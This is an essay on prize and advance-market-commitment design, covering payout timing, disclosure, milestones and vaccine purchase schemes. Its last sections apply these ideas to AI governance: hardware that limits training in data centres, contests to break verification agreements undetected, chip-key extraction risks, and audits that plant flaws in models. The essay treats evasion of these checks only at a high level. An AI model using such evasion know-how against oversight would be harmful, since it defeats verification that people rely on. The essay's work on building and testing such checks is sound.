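When the sponsor can observe effort, it pays more for the later solution, because extra money for the weaker solver saves more time. If the sponsor could not observe effort and offered the same terms, the stronger solver could pretend to be the weaker one by taking two years, which would cost only $50,000 and leave a profit of $150,000. To prevent this, the sponsor has to pay more for finishing early.

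Körpeoğlu proves both results for a large population of solvers, and also that payment by finishing time beats a fixed payment to each winner when effort is hidden. In the example, payment by finishing time saves almost a year. The proofs assume that solvers know exactly how long the work will take, which is rarely true of research. When luck also affects the finishing time, paying a larger group may be better than paying only the most expert solvers.

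Most sponsors of open prizes can't observe effort, so under this model they have a reason to let the payout fall. But a sponsor who funds a few teams and can audit their work may do better by paying more to a team that started further behind.

### Setting the dates

Before choosing a deadline, a designer should estimate the shortest time in which a capable team could finish. The estimate has to include time for raising money and waiting for suppliers, which took up much of the lunar contest. SpaceIL, founded in 2011, took eight years to reach its landing attempt, which failed. That was longer than the entire original contest. A very short window mostly attracts people who already have an idea and some free time, as in the 2022 contest on getting AI systems to report what they know, which lasted only weeks.

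A deadline that is too late is usually safer than one that is too early. If AI makes the problem much easier than expected, a solver can still claim the prize in the first month, and the sponsor loses nothing by having allowed ten years. If the deadline is too early, the sponsor may not get a solution at all. A late deadline is less safe when a solver will put off the work until the end, but a higher payout in the first year or two may help.

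The sponsor should also state in advance when it will extend the deadline, for how long and how many times. The lunar contest's requirement of a documented launch contract was useful because judges could check it, but a contract showed little about how much work remained. SpaceIL signed one for a 2017 launch but did not launch until 2019, and TeamIndus lost its contract. A successful test of the finished equipment would be better evidence.

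Everyone should hear about an extension at the same time. According to GeekWire, the five lunar finalists knew about the March 2018 deadline before the public did, because it was in their agreements with the foundation. That did little harm when only they could still win, but in an open contest early notice would favour insiders over people deciding whether to enter.

A payout that falls gradually can make deadline extensions unnecessary. Suppose the payout is $20 million until a target date and then drops by $500,000 a month. A team that finishes a year late still earns $14 million, so the sponsor has no extension to negotiate. The payout reaches zero 40 months after the target date, so the sponsor's money is tied up for longer than with a strict deadline, but the team knows how much each month of delay will cost it.

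Finally, the sponsor should state in the rules what happens to unspent money. XPRIZE's *A NEW ERA* puts the total paid to the lunar teams at $7.25 million, including the $1 million that SpaceIL received after the contest, so most of the $30 million on offer went unspent. McDowell suggested moving unclaimed prize money to a new competition. Promising this at the outset makes the deadline more believable, because the money already has another use. It also gives solvers more reason to trust the judging, since the sponsor can't save money by rejecting a borderline entry.

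## Several solvers: sharing the prize, disclosing progress and paying for milestones

When several solvers work on the same problem, the sponsor can do more than vary the payout with the date of success. It can also divide the money among everyone who succeeds, keep secret who has succeeded so far, or pay for part of a solution. These choices matter most when nobody knows whether the problem can be solved, because each solver learns from the others' failures.

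Suppose a problem has a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and two solvers work on it for one period. If it is feasible, each has a 50 percent chance of solving it in that time. A solver who fails and knows nothing about the other's result should lower their estimate of feasibility to 33 percent. If the sponsor has promised to announce any success and announces nothing, the solver learns that the rival has failed too and should lower the estimate to 20 percent. The sponsor's promise has therefore made the solver more likely to give up.

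### Hiding successes and sharing the prize

Halac and colleagues use a two-period example of this kind in *Contests for Experimentation*. Suppose the prize is $1 million and each period of work costs a solver $90,000. The sponsor gains nothing from a second solution.

In a public winner-takes-all contest, the sponsor announces each success immediately and pays the first solver to succeed. If both solvers succeed in the same period, they split the prize, so a success earns $750,000 on average while the rival is also working. Expected winnings in the first period are 0.5 × 0.5 × $750,000, or $187,500, so both solvers work. If both fail, expected winnings in the second period fall to 0.2 × 0.5 × $750,000, or $75,000, which is less than the cost of working, so both stop.

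Now suppose the sponsor says nothing until the end of the second period and then splits the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded. A solver who failed in the first period doesn't know how the rival did. There is a one in six chance that the rival succeeded, which would mean the problem is feasible. Another period of work would then have a 50 percent chance of earning half the prize, for an expected value of $250,000. There is a five in six chance that the rival also failed, in which case the work is worth $75,000, as before. The average is about $104,000, so both solvers continue.

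| Contest | Expected winnings from a second period of work | Do solvers continue at a cost of $90,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Public, winner takes all | $75,000 | No |
| Public, equal shares | $75,000 | No |
| Hidden, winner takes all | $62,500 | No |
| Hidden, equal shares | $104,000 | Yes |

Neither sharing the prize nor hiding successes helps on its own. If successes are public, solvers know when neither of them has succeeded yet, and the promise of a share for late finishers gives them no extra reason to continue. It only encourages a solver to continue after the rival has succeeded, when the sponsor no longer needs the work. If successes are hidden but the winner takes everything, a solver who imagines that the rival has succeeded becomes more confident that the problem can be solved, but also expects to be too late for the money. Hiding successes encourages a solver only if a late finisher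 can still receive part of the prize.

In this example, the hidden, shared contest raises the chance of a solution from 38 to 47 percent. A sponsor with more money could get the same result by keeping the contest public and raising the prize to $1.2 million. The hidden contest requires a prize of at least $864,000. Halac and colleagues note that the economist Sofia Moroni found that full disclosure is best when the sponsor has no budget limit.

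The solvers bear part of the cost. There is a 25 percent chance that one of them spends $90,000 in the second period on a problem the other has already solved. Together they spend an extra $135,000 on average, which raises the chance of a solution by about nine percentage points. For a sponsor that counts the solvers' costs as well as its own, the hidden contest is worthwhile here only if a solution is worth more than $1.44 million.

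### When each design works better

In the full model, solvers can stop at any moment. The table applies the model's formulas to a $1 million prize, a cost of $90,000 a year, a success rate of 0.5 a year and a 50 percent chance that the problem is feasible.

| Solvers | Public, winner takes all: longest time each works | Chance of a solution | Hidden, equal shares: longest time each works | Chance of a solution |
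|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 years | 39% | 3.0 years | 39% |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 39% | 2.0 years | 44% |
| 3 | 1.0 year | 39% | 1.5 years | 45% |
| 5 | 0.6 years | 39% | 1.0 year | 46% |

In the public contest, extra solvers speed up the work but do not raise the chance of a solution, because everyone stops when the shared belief falls to 18 percent and more solvers only reach that point sooner. In the hidden contest, extra solvers raise the chance of a solution, although most of the gain comes from the second solver.

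The choice depends on what a solver would do after learning that others had succeeded. When n successful solvers share the prize, one more period of work on a feasible problem earns about λ × w / n. Halac and colleagues find that the public winner-takes-all contest is best if this is less than the cost of the work even when n is two, and that the hidden contest is best if it exceeds the cost even when every solver shares the prize. In between, the sponsor should stay silent until a certain number of solvers have succeeded (five, with the numbers in the table), then announce it and stop the contest.

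With two solvers, this rule implies that if the problem has at most a 50 percent chance of being feasible, any prize large enough to get them to start work also makes the hidden contest better. The public contest is better only when solvers are fairly confident that the problem is feasible and the prize is small. For example, with a 90 percent chance of feasibility and a $300,000 prize, a solver would start work but would not continue for half the money.

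In Columbia Business School's *How to Design a Winning Innovation Contest* (2014), Halac described the best contest as one where successes are at first announced and the first solver takes the whole prize. After a date set in advance, successes are hidden and successful solvers share the prize equally. The 2016 version of the paper shows that no timed switch of this kind beats the best contest in which successes stay hidden until enough solvers have succeeded.

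A hidden contest is harder to run in practice than in the model. The sponsor can't publish or openly use a solution before the deadline, so it may hold a finished result for a year while other solvers repeat the work. The design is therefore a poor choice for urgent problems. The sponsor also needs solvers to keep their success secret. In the two-period example, a successful solver has a financial reason to do so, because a rival who hears that the problem is feasible will work harder to win half the prize. But a researcher who wants credit for being first may publish anyway.

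The benefit also depends on solvers learning about the same thing. If each solver's approach could fail for reasons unrelated to the other approaches, one solver's failure isn't bad news for the others, so there is no reason to hide it.

Regular announcements would shorten the wait. In *Optimal Feedback in Contests* (2020), Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues propose a contest that runs in cycles of fixed length. If anyone succeeds during a cycle, the contest ends when the cycle does, and everyone who succeeded shares the prize equally. Otherwise the sponsor announces that nobody has succeeded and starts another cycle. This design gets the most work out of solvers for a given prize when everyone knows the problem is feasible. When feasibility is in doubt, each of these announcements gives solvers the bad news that the hidden contest keeps from them.

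### How many solvers to admit

Real solvers differ in how they approach a problem, so another entrant may improve the chance of a solution more than the model of Halac and colleagues allows. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this with 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write software. TopCoder divided the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people and gave several rooms the same problems. People competed for money and recognition mainly within their own room, so the researchers could compare results on the same problem with different numbers of rivals.

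Scores fell throughout the field as the number of rivals grew, which suggests that people tried less hard when they were less likely to win. The best score fell less than the others, because each extra person added another chance of an outstanding answer. On problems that drew on several areas of knowledge, where the right approach was harder to foresee, these extra chances mattered more, rivals discouraged people less, and the best score rose as rivals were added.

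The contests lasted 75 minutes, and TopCoder's staff had tried the problems beforehand, so entrants were unsure how to solve a problem but had little reason to doubt that it was solvable. The study supports admitting more people when nobody knows which method will work. It is weaker evidence about problems that may have no solution, where a large field may also mean more people giving up at once.

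Who enters can matter as much as how many enter. Boudreau and colleagues cite research on InnoCentive, a platform where each scientific problem typically attracts about 250 people. The research found that solvers were more likely to succeed on problems further from their own field. A sponsor who invites only recognised specialists would exclude many of these solvers.

*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) finds that the best number of entrants depends on how many attempts each one can make. In their model, each attempt has a cost and produces a result of random quality. After each attempt, a solver decides whether to submit the result or try again, and the best submission wins a fixed prize.

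If solvers can make as many attempts as they like, their combined spending equals the prize on average, regardless of how many solvers there are. Suppose the prize is $1 million and each attempt costs $20,000. With two solvers, each makes 25 attempts on average and submits only a result in the top 4 percent of what an attempt can produce. With ten, each makes five attempts on average and submits anything in the top 20 percent. The winning entry is on average in the top 1.3 percent with two solvers and the top 1.8 percent with ten. Two is the best number of solvers in this version of the model, whatever the distribution of quality, although the difference here is small.

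The result can reverse when time or equipment limits the number of attempts. If each solver can make only five, two solvers produce at most ten results, and the best is on average in the top 9 percent of possible results. Ten solvers can produce 50, and the best is then on average in the top 2 percent. Having more solvers is therefore worthwhile when attempts are limited and a few results are worth far more than the rest.

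Ozdenoren and Erkurt also correct an error in Taylor's tournament model, which implied that adding a rival always makes the others settle for a worse result. When attempts cost little but are limited in number, another rival can make everyone hold out for a better result. In very large fields, more rivals again make solvers settle for less, so the correction weakens the case for a very small field but doesn't support unlimited entry.

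This model assumes solvers know how likely an attempt is to produce a result of any given quality, so it fits a search through many possible drug compounds better than a first attempt at a problem nobody understands.

### Paying the runner-up

A solver who falls behind may quit, which leaves the sponsor depending on the leader. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) studies two contestants who can see each other's progress and choose between a steady method and a risky one. The trailing contestant chooses the risky method no matter how poor its average result, because the leader could match the steady method and stay ahead. If the gap becomes too large, the trailing contestant quits. The leader sometimes also takes risks when the rival is about to quit, to push it out.

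Paying the loser can keep both contestants working. Suppose the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year and the follower at 0.1, and each spends $100,000 a year. Liu recommends splitting the money almost equally if the total budget is above a threshold, which Liu's formula puts at about $333,000 in this case. A sponsor with less than that can't afford to keep the follower working indefinitely and should give the winner everything.

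The split doesn't always have to be so even. In this example, with a budget of $500,000, the first prize can be as high as $375,000, because the remaining $125,000 just covers the follower's costs. If both contestants keep working, the average wait for a solution is 20 months, compared with 24 months if the follower quits at the start.

However, contestants in Liu's model have to keep spending to stay in, and those who quit get nothing. A sponsor who can't check whether contestants are still spending would pay second prizes to people who entered and then did no work. The design suits a contest between a few funded teams whose spending the sponsor can audit. In an open contest, the runner-up should have to submit something of value.

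Payments to losers can also weaken effort. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model of unlimited search, effort depends only on the average prize and the prize for last place. Suppose three solvers compete for a total of $900,000 and each attempt costs $30,000. Each solver makes ten attempts on average, whether the winner takes all the money or shares it with the runner-up. If the sponsor moves $150,000 of the total to last place, the average falls to five. With three or more solvers, a second prize therefore doesn't reduce effort in this model as long as the solver who comes last gets nothing.

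### Paying for progress before the end

The sponsor can also reward a solver who is ahead partway through, or the first to reach an intermediate goal. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) studied such payments using 57 contests on Kaggle, a platform where people compete to make accurate predictions from data. The average prize was about $30,000, and a public leaderboard showed everyone's scores.

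Someone deciding whether to submit an entry to this kind of contest has two reasons to hold back. The current best score may be too hard to beat, and early in the contest, anyone who takes the lead will probably lose it before the end. An interim prize reduces the second problem, because the winner keeps it even if a rival later takes the lead. But it also leaves less money for the final prize and encourages people to submit good entries earlier, which makes the leader harder to beat.

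Lemus and Marshall used the behaviour of the top ten entrants in each contest to estimate their costs and chances of improvement, then simulated other ways of paying out the same total.

| Payment scheme | Change in submissions, scheme fitted to each contest | Change in submissions, same scheme for every contest |
|---|---|---|
| Six prizes for the leader at equal intervals | +31% | +30% |
| One milestone prize for the whole sum | +31% | -85% |
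| A milestone prize and a final prize | +37% | +8% |

Combining a milestone prize with a final prize worked best, but only if the sponsor set the right milestone for each contest. A score that is easy to reach in one contest may be out of reach in another, so using the same milestone everywhere was disastrous when the whole prize depended on it. Prizes on fixed dates worked almost as well without being adjusted for each contest. Among schemes that used the same six-date schedule for every contest, the best paid 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of the money on the first four dates and 25 percent on each of the last two. Sponsors who don't know how hard a problem is should therefore prefer fixed dates to fixed scores, as long as they can rank partial results.

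The 37 percent increase in submissions raised the best score by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The schemes look more attractive as a way to save money, since Lemus and Marshall estimate that a well-chosen one could match the original results for about half the prize.

They also ran a randomised trial with 405 students in 81 groups of five. Each group had 11 days to solve the same prediction problem for $100 in prizes. In some groups, the final leader would get the full sum. In others, the leader after nine days would get $30 and the final leader $70. In the rest, the first person to reach a set score would get $30 and the final leader $70.

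The milestone reduced the best entry's prediction error by about 0.05, compared with an average error of 0.17 across all the groups. The interim prize for the leader had no clear effect on the error. Neither scheme clearly changed the total number of submissions, but both led solvers to do more of their work earlier. The researchers set the milestone using winning scores from an earlier experiment with the same problem, so they knew much more about its difficulty than most research prize sponsors do.

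Larger contests have also used staged payments. The Netflix Prize offered $50,000 a year to the leading team if it had improved the company's predictions by at least 1 percent, while the $1 million main prize stayed open, as Ely and colleagues describe. XPRIZE Carbon Removal, a $100 million contest for removing carbon dioxide from the air, set aside up to $15 million for 15 competitors after the first year. It reserved $50 million for the winner and $30 million for three runners-up, according to Lemus and Marshall.

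### Paying for publication

A team that is halfway to a solution has good reason to keep its method secret, and its rivals may then spend years rediscovering it. The sponsor can reduce this waste by paying for an intermediate result only after the team has published the method in enough detail for others to use it.

The payment has to make up for the team's lost head start. Suppose two teams are competing for a final prize of $1 million on a feasible problem that needs two breakthroughs. Each team spends $100,000 a year and makes breakthroughs at a rate of 0.5 a year. One team has just made the first breakthrough.

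| | Leading team keeps its method secret | Leading team publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leading team's chance of winning | 75% | 50% |
| Average time until a solution | 18 months | 12 months |
| Both teams' further spending | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Leading team's expected profit before any milestone payment | $600,000 | $400,000 |

The milestone must pay at least $200,000 to make publication worthwhile. If the sponsor has only $1 million in total, it can offer $160,000 for the milestone and $840,000 for the solution, because a smaller final prize makes the head start less valuable. Netflix set its yearly award at 5 percent of the main prize. That proportion would be much too small here unless the team also valued the credit for publishing first.

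The milestone offer should lapse once somebody submits a full solution. If it didn't, the leading team could keep its method secret until it had finished and then collect both payments. The intermediate result must also be useful in itself or clearly necessary for the solution, because teams will otherwise work towards the milestone and stop there.

*Dynamic Development Contests*, by Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan, studies a two-stage race on a problem that everyone knows is feasible. In this setting, announcing that a team has reached a milestone, without revealing how, only discourages the team that is behind. The sponsor can offset this by promising a larger prize if both teams complete the first stage.

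With the costs and success rates in the table above, a fixed prize would have to be $600,000 to keep both teams working throughout. The sponsor could instead offer $400,000 and raise it to $600,000 only if the second team also completes the first stage before anyone wins. The chance of winning the larger prize keeps the trailing team working, and the sponsor pays $500,000 on average, which equals the teams' expected spending.

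If the sponsor can't afford to keep both teams working throughout, Khorasani and colleagues recommend saying nothing for an initial period, then checking on the teams at random times and announcing any progress. This advice may not apply to a problem whose first stage could be impossible, because news that a rival has completed the stage also shows that it can be done, and a team that was about to quit could decide to continue.

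## Buying a quantity in advance: advance market commitments

All the prizes discussed so far pay once for a solution. That is enough for a proof, but a working vaccine does little good until somebody builds a factory and millions of people receive it. An advance market commitment pays by the unit, so the supplier's income depends on how many people use the product as well as on whether it works.

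### The fund, the price cap and the co-payment

Suppose a sponsor sets aside $300 million for a vaccine that doesn't exist yet. Once a supplier has a vaccine that meets the specification, poor countries order doses at $1 each, and the fund adds $3 a dose until it runs out after 100 million doses. In return, the supplier agrees to charge no more than $1 for each later dose. The supplier can therefore recover its research costs from the early doses, without keeping the vaccine expensive for decades.

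The $1 co-payment also tests whether countries want the product. A sponsor who writes a specification years ahead may leave out something users care about, or the need may disappear. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) gives the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic engineering has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Countries would order none, so the fund would pay nothing, whereas the sponsor of an ordinary prize would still have to pay for a vaccine that met the specification.

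### How bargaining discourages investment

A supplier has to pay for research and factories before it sells anything. By the time it negotiates a price, it can't get that money back, and a large buyer can push the price down towards the cost of production. A supplier that expects this will invest too little. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020), the same three economists model a donor who buys vaccines for a poor country from a single supplier. Suppose a dose costs $1 to make, and financing the capacity for it costs another $2 a year. The donor values the first dose at $10, and the value of each further dose falls steadily, reaching zero at 100 million doses a year. More capacity is worthwhile as long as the next dose is worth more than $3, so the supplier should build enough for 70 million doses a year.

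But suppose bargaining gives the supplier only 40 percent of the difference between a dose's value and its production cost. To recover $2 from that share, the supplier needs a difference of at least $5, so it builds capacity only for the 40 million doses a year that are worth $6 or more.

Kremer and colleagues show that a plain subsidy, in which a fund of fixed size pays a set amount per dose, adds no capacity. A supplier with a small factory still collects the whole fund, only more slowly, and loses nothing by waiting as long as the fund earns interest on the unspent money. They also show that the subsidy usually adds no capacity when several suppliers compete.

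A supply commitment solves this by linking the money to capacity. A supplier that promises a tenth of the target quantity can draw only a tenth of the fund. A stricter version, called a forcing contract, pays nothing unless the supplier delivers the full quantity. The table applies the model's formulas to the example, with an interest rate of 5 percent. The donor's gain is the value it places on the doses minus everything it pays, including the yearly cost of the fund.

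| Contract | Fund | Doses a year | Donor's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | None | 40 million | $168 million |
| Plain subsidy | $1 billion | 40 million | $148 million |
| Supply commitment | $1 billion | 50 million | $175 million |
| Forcing contract | $900 million | 70 million | $213 million |

The supply commitment does only slightly better than no commitment, because the donor pays the same rate for every dose and limits the quantity to save money. If the supplier kept half the bargaining gains instead of 40 percent, it would build more on its own and no supply commitment would be worth offering. The forcing contract does much better, but the donor must know the supplier's costs to set the right quantity.

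The timing of the subsidy matters less here than in earlier sections. Under a supply commitment, a high rate for a short time gives the same incentive as a low rate for a long time if the present value per dose of capacity is equal. But if the donor can take the money back and spend it on something else, the subsidy becomes one more thing to bargain over, and plain subsidies give no incentive to invest.

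### Close and distant technologies

Kremer and colleagues distinguish technologies that are close to market from distant ones that still need substantial research. Both the donor and the supplier may be unsure whether a distant technology can work. Trials may already have shown that a close one works, but the supplier knows much more than the donor about what it will cost to produce. Ignorance about feasibility and ignorance about cost, two of the kinds described in the first section, call for different designs.

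A plain subsidy can work for a distant technology even though it adds no capacity. A supplier either does the research or doesn't, and its decision depends on the total it expects to earn. In the example, the supplier keeps only 40 percent of the fund's value after bargaining, because the donor recovers the rest through lower prices. If research costs $200 million more than the supplier could otherwise earn back, the fund has to be $500 million. This assumes the research is certain to succeed, and the fund would have to be larger if the chance of success were only 50 percent.

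The co-payment is also more important for a distant technology, because the donor can't describe a good product precisely so far ahead. In the model, a supplier can save the cost of research by making something useless that meets the specification. A country can't be trusted to reject it, because the country and the supplier can trade it to unlock the fund and split the money. The co-payment, which Kremer and colleagues call a "kill switch", prevents this because a country that has to pay even a small amount has no reason to take part.

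For a close technology, a co-payment may do more harm than good. In the vaccine programme described below, countries paid $0.20 a dose. Kremer and colleagues calculate that if dropping this charge had raised the number of doses by just 0.2 percent, it would have been at least as cost-effective as health programmes that just met the World Health Organization's standard for high cost-effectiveness.

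A distant target can cost the donor less than a close one, even though the donor has to pay for research. If the supplier of a close product knows its costs and the donor doesn't, a low-cost supplier can pretend to have high costs. The donor then has to leave it extra profit or buy less from high-cost suppliers. Before research on a distant product starts, the supplier may not know its costs either, in which case it has no such advantage.

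The donor also has to decide how many suppliers to pay. If a product is close to being developed, holding back part of the fund for later entrants can bring competition and protect against shortages. When the product is still far off, the main difficulty is getting any firm to start, and reserving money for later entrants makes it less profitable to be first.

Donors may choose close targets for political reasons. Companies with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby, and politicians want results while they are still in office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some for close targets and some for distant ones.

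### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. This was a close target, because a vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed and vaccines that covered the strains in poorer countries were in late trials.

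Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the programme in 2009. Suppliers competed for ten-year contracts with a price cap of $3.50 a dose. Planners expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a supplier that committed to 30 million of them secured 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. GSK and Pfizer each made that commitment in 2010 and later expanded it. The design followed advice from a group of economists, including Kremer, Levin and Snyder, to replace an earlier plan for a plain subsidy.

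By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and suppliers were delivering more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half of the children in the eligible countries were receiving the full course, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but they can't say how many of the vaccinated children would have received a vaccine without the commitment.

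Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment. In Gavi countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. The rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages, which fits the idea that the commitment increased capacity. But this compares only two vaccines, and countries may have been keener to prevent pneumonia.

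The consultancy Dalberg, in a later evaluation summarised by Gavi, compared the programme with three other vaccines and concluded that the commitment had probably raised coverage, although demand might have been high without it. Supply grew, but there were serious shortages in the first three or four years. Gavi and UNICEF repeatedly overestimated demand, which made manufacturers less confident. Competition did little to lower prices, partly because the third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only in 2019.

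Dalberg found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new vaccines already in development, and the Boston Consulting Group's 2015 evaluation had reached a similar conclusion. Gavi reports that two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development when the donors chose the target, and that companies with earlier-stage candidates ran into technical and regulatory difficulties that the money did not solve. The commitment did lead manufacturers to develop multi-dose vials, which made supply cheaper and easier to expand.

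The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the donors chose the wrong disease. The vaccine already existed, and poor countries lacked it because it was expensive. The criticism is fair, since the programme listed faster research among its aims. It also means the programme was a poor test of whether an advance market commitment can cause an invention.

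The Covid-19 vaccines provide only slightly better evidence. In 2020 the American government promised Pfizer about $2 billion for its first 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues note that this resembles a forcing contract and that Pfizer signed it early in development. But a company with a working Covid vaccine would have had plenty of customers anyway, so we can learn little from the contract's success about products that nobody else wants to buy.

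### Paying too much on purpose

Activists complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the donors had to offer at least the lowest price the suppliers would accept, which could be well above the production cost. The donors didn't know that price, and guessing too low risked leaving millions of children without a vaccine. By their estimate, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 percent risk that the suppliers would refuse $2.

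The appendix to their paper shows how sensitive this figure is. A dose saved about 0.063 years of healthy life and, at the lower price, would have cost the donors about $3.55, including the subsidy and delivery. The break-even risk is the $1.50 saved on the price divided by the net value of a dose at the lower price. That value depends on what the donors would have to pay to save a year of healthy life another way.

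| Cost of a healthy year elsewhere | Value of a dose | Refusal risk above which $3.50 is better |
|---|---|---|
| $1,638 | $103 | 1.5% |
| $500 | $31.50 | 5.4% |
| $150 | $9.45 | 25% |

The argument for a generous price therefore depends on the vaccine being very cost-effective. Kremer and colleagues relied on an estimate that each healthy year of life it saved cost $83. Chen and colleagues (2024), using more evidence from poorer countries, estimated 851 international dollars, which adjust for differences in local prices. The two figures aren't directly comparable. But if the benefit of a dose were small enough to produce the higher figure, the 1.5 percent in the first row would become about 24 percent. In the second row, the vaccine would not be worth buying even at the lower price.

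The calculation also treats a refusal as final. Suppose the donors could offer $2, wait six months, and then offer $3.50 for what remained of a ten-year programme. A refusal would then reduce the benefits by about 5 percent. With the figures in the first row, starting at $2 would be better if the risk of refusal was below about 23 percent. But as with the rising payouts discussed earlier, the only two companies ready to sell might have refused $2 and waited for the second offer.

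Later events suggest that the donors could have paid less. Both suppliers kept selling at $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues think at least one would probably have joined at a lower price. The donors couldn't have known this in 2009, so their original offer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### Devices that limit what a data centre can do

The most concrete proposal for buying AI safety by the unit concerns hardware. Governments that agree to limit the training of powerful AI models need a way to check that others are complying. Most chips used to run AI models can also train them, according to the *Summary* (2026) of possible verification methods by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. An operator could therefore claim to be doing only inference (running an already trained model) while secretly training a new one.

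*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project has argued for retrofitting data centres so that they can do only inference. OscarD suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of the devices this would require, or a prize for a working prototype that meets cost and quality targets.

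One possible device would limit how quickly racks of chips can exchange data. Training usually requires chips to share huge updates to the model, while users' questions and the answers are small. If a model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and an update takes one byte for each, sending one full update through a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours.

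Even if a sponsor specifies that speed limit precisely, a device that meets it and seriously slows training today may not do so in three years, because some newer training methods exchange much less data. The winning condition should instead state how much the device has to slow training when an expert team is trying to get around it.

The team should attack the hardware as well. MIRI warns that the security on current chips isn't designed to stop a well-funded attacker from extracting the secret key that identifies a chip. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* says hardware probably can't stop a hostile state that doesn't mind being caught, but considers it more promising against operators who want to cheat without detection. A specification should therefore define which kind of attacker the device has to resist.

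The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a contest in August 2026 that could supply such a test. Teams would receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. They could then win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected, or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP also proposed simpler prizes for well-defined parts of the problem, such as inferring from a data centre's power use what kind of work it is doing. Philanthropists could pay for these prizes, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the programme.

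Most of these technologies don't have working prototypes yet. IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, even by an optimistic count. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a small team can't easily test its ideas, and prize money comes too late to help. Longview's call offered $2 million to $10 million in grants for such work, including designs, prototypes and attempts to break them.

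Verification hardware is thus mostly a distant target, although some parts are close. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, checking AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years. One scheme would need both special-purpose hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results privately. A commitment to buy only the hardware might leave its owners with equipment they couldn't use.

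A sensible order would be to pay for prototypes and access to test equipment first, then hold a contest to break the prototypes, and only then commit to buying a quantity. By that stage the sponsor would know much more about whether the devices work, but still less than the supplier about what they cost to make. It should then tie the money to committed production, as Gavi did.

### Who would buy the devices

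A country that buys a vaccine wants its children to have it, but a data centre operator has little reason to want a device that limits what its own chips can do. Operators may refuse even a heavily subsidised device unless the law requires one, and if it does, they will buy any device that satisfies the rule, however bad it is. A co-payment from the operator therefore does not show whether the device works.

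A co-payment should come from the government or company checking the agreement, because it needs the device to work and would have reason to reject one it didn't trust. If the American and Chinese governments each had to help pay for the devices in the other's data centres, both would want evidence that the devices were hard to bypass. They would also have to be sure the devices weren't being used to spy on them.

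The number of sales depends heavily on politics. The AI Futures Project's plan calls for declarations and retrofits covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, as Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The market would be enormous if governments agreed to the plan, but there might be almost no market if they didn't.

Suppose a device costs $20 million to develop, has a 50 percent chance of working, and sells at a price that just covers manufacture. A supplier that expected to sell 10,000 devices would need a subsidy of $4,000 on each to break even on average. If the supplier saw only a one in five chance of an agreement, and nobody would buy the device without one, it would need $20,000 on each, and the sponsor would have to set aside $200 million.

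A sponsor could instead guarantee to buy 2,000 devices for a pilot data centre, whether or not governments reach an agreement. A subsidy of $20,000 per device would again be enough, but the sponsor would have to set aside only $40 million, plus the cost of making the devices. The average subsidy paid is $20 million in both cases. But the guarantee is easier for a small supplier to accept, and the devices would be available before negotiators needed them. IFP recommends building a data centre of this kind to show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost.

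Some buyers might want related hardware for their own reasons. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, and chip owners may have to prove where their chips are to comply with export controls. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities for national security and emergency services that operators could build now with proven technology. These facilities are designed to protect models from spies, not to prove to a rival that nobody is training a new one. But a supplier that can sell the same tamper-resistant enclosure for both purposes needs a smaller subsidy.

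### Audits and interpretability tools

Audits of AI models are easy to count, and the hold-up problem could well apply to them. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so an audit firm that spends a year training specialists may have to accept whatever price those companies offer. A sponsor could encourage more firms to train auditors by promising a share of a fund to each firm that commits to a certain number of audits a year.

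Quality is much harder to specify. A careless audit could still meet a rule that requires 500 hours of work and coverage of a list of risks. Asking developers for a co-payment could make this worse, because a developer may prefer the auditor who finds the fewest problems. It would be better to ask an insurer, a regulator or a large customer, since each has more to lose if a dangerous model passes.

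The sponsor could also plant flaws in some of the models and pay only when auditors find them. Suppose it orders 100 audits, hides one flaw in each of ten models and pays $1 million for each flaw found. A careful firm that finds 80 percent of the flaws earns an average of $80,000 per audit, while a careless one that finds 20 percent earns $20,000. If careful audits cost $50,000 each and careless ones $25,000, only the careful firm makes a profit. This works only if the planted flaws resemble real ones closely enough that auditors can't specialise in finding planted ones.

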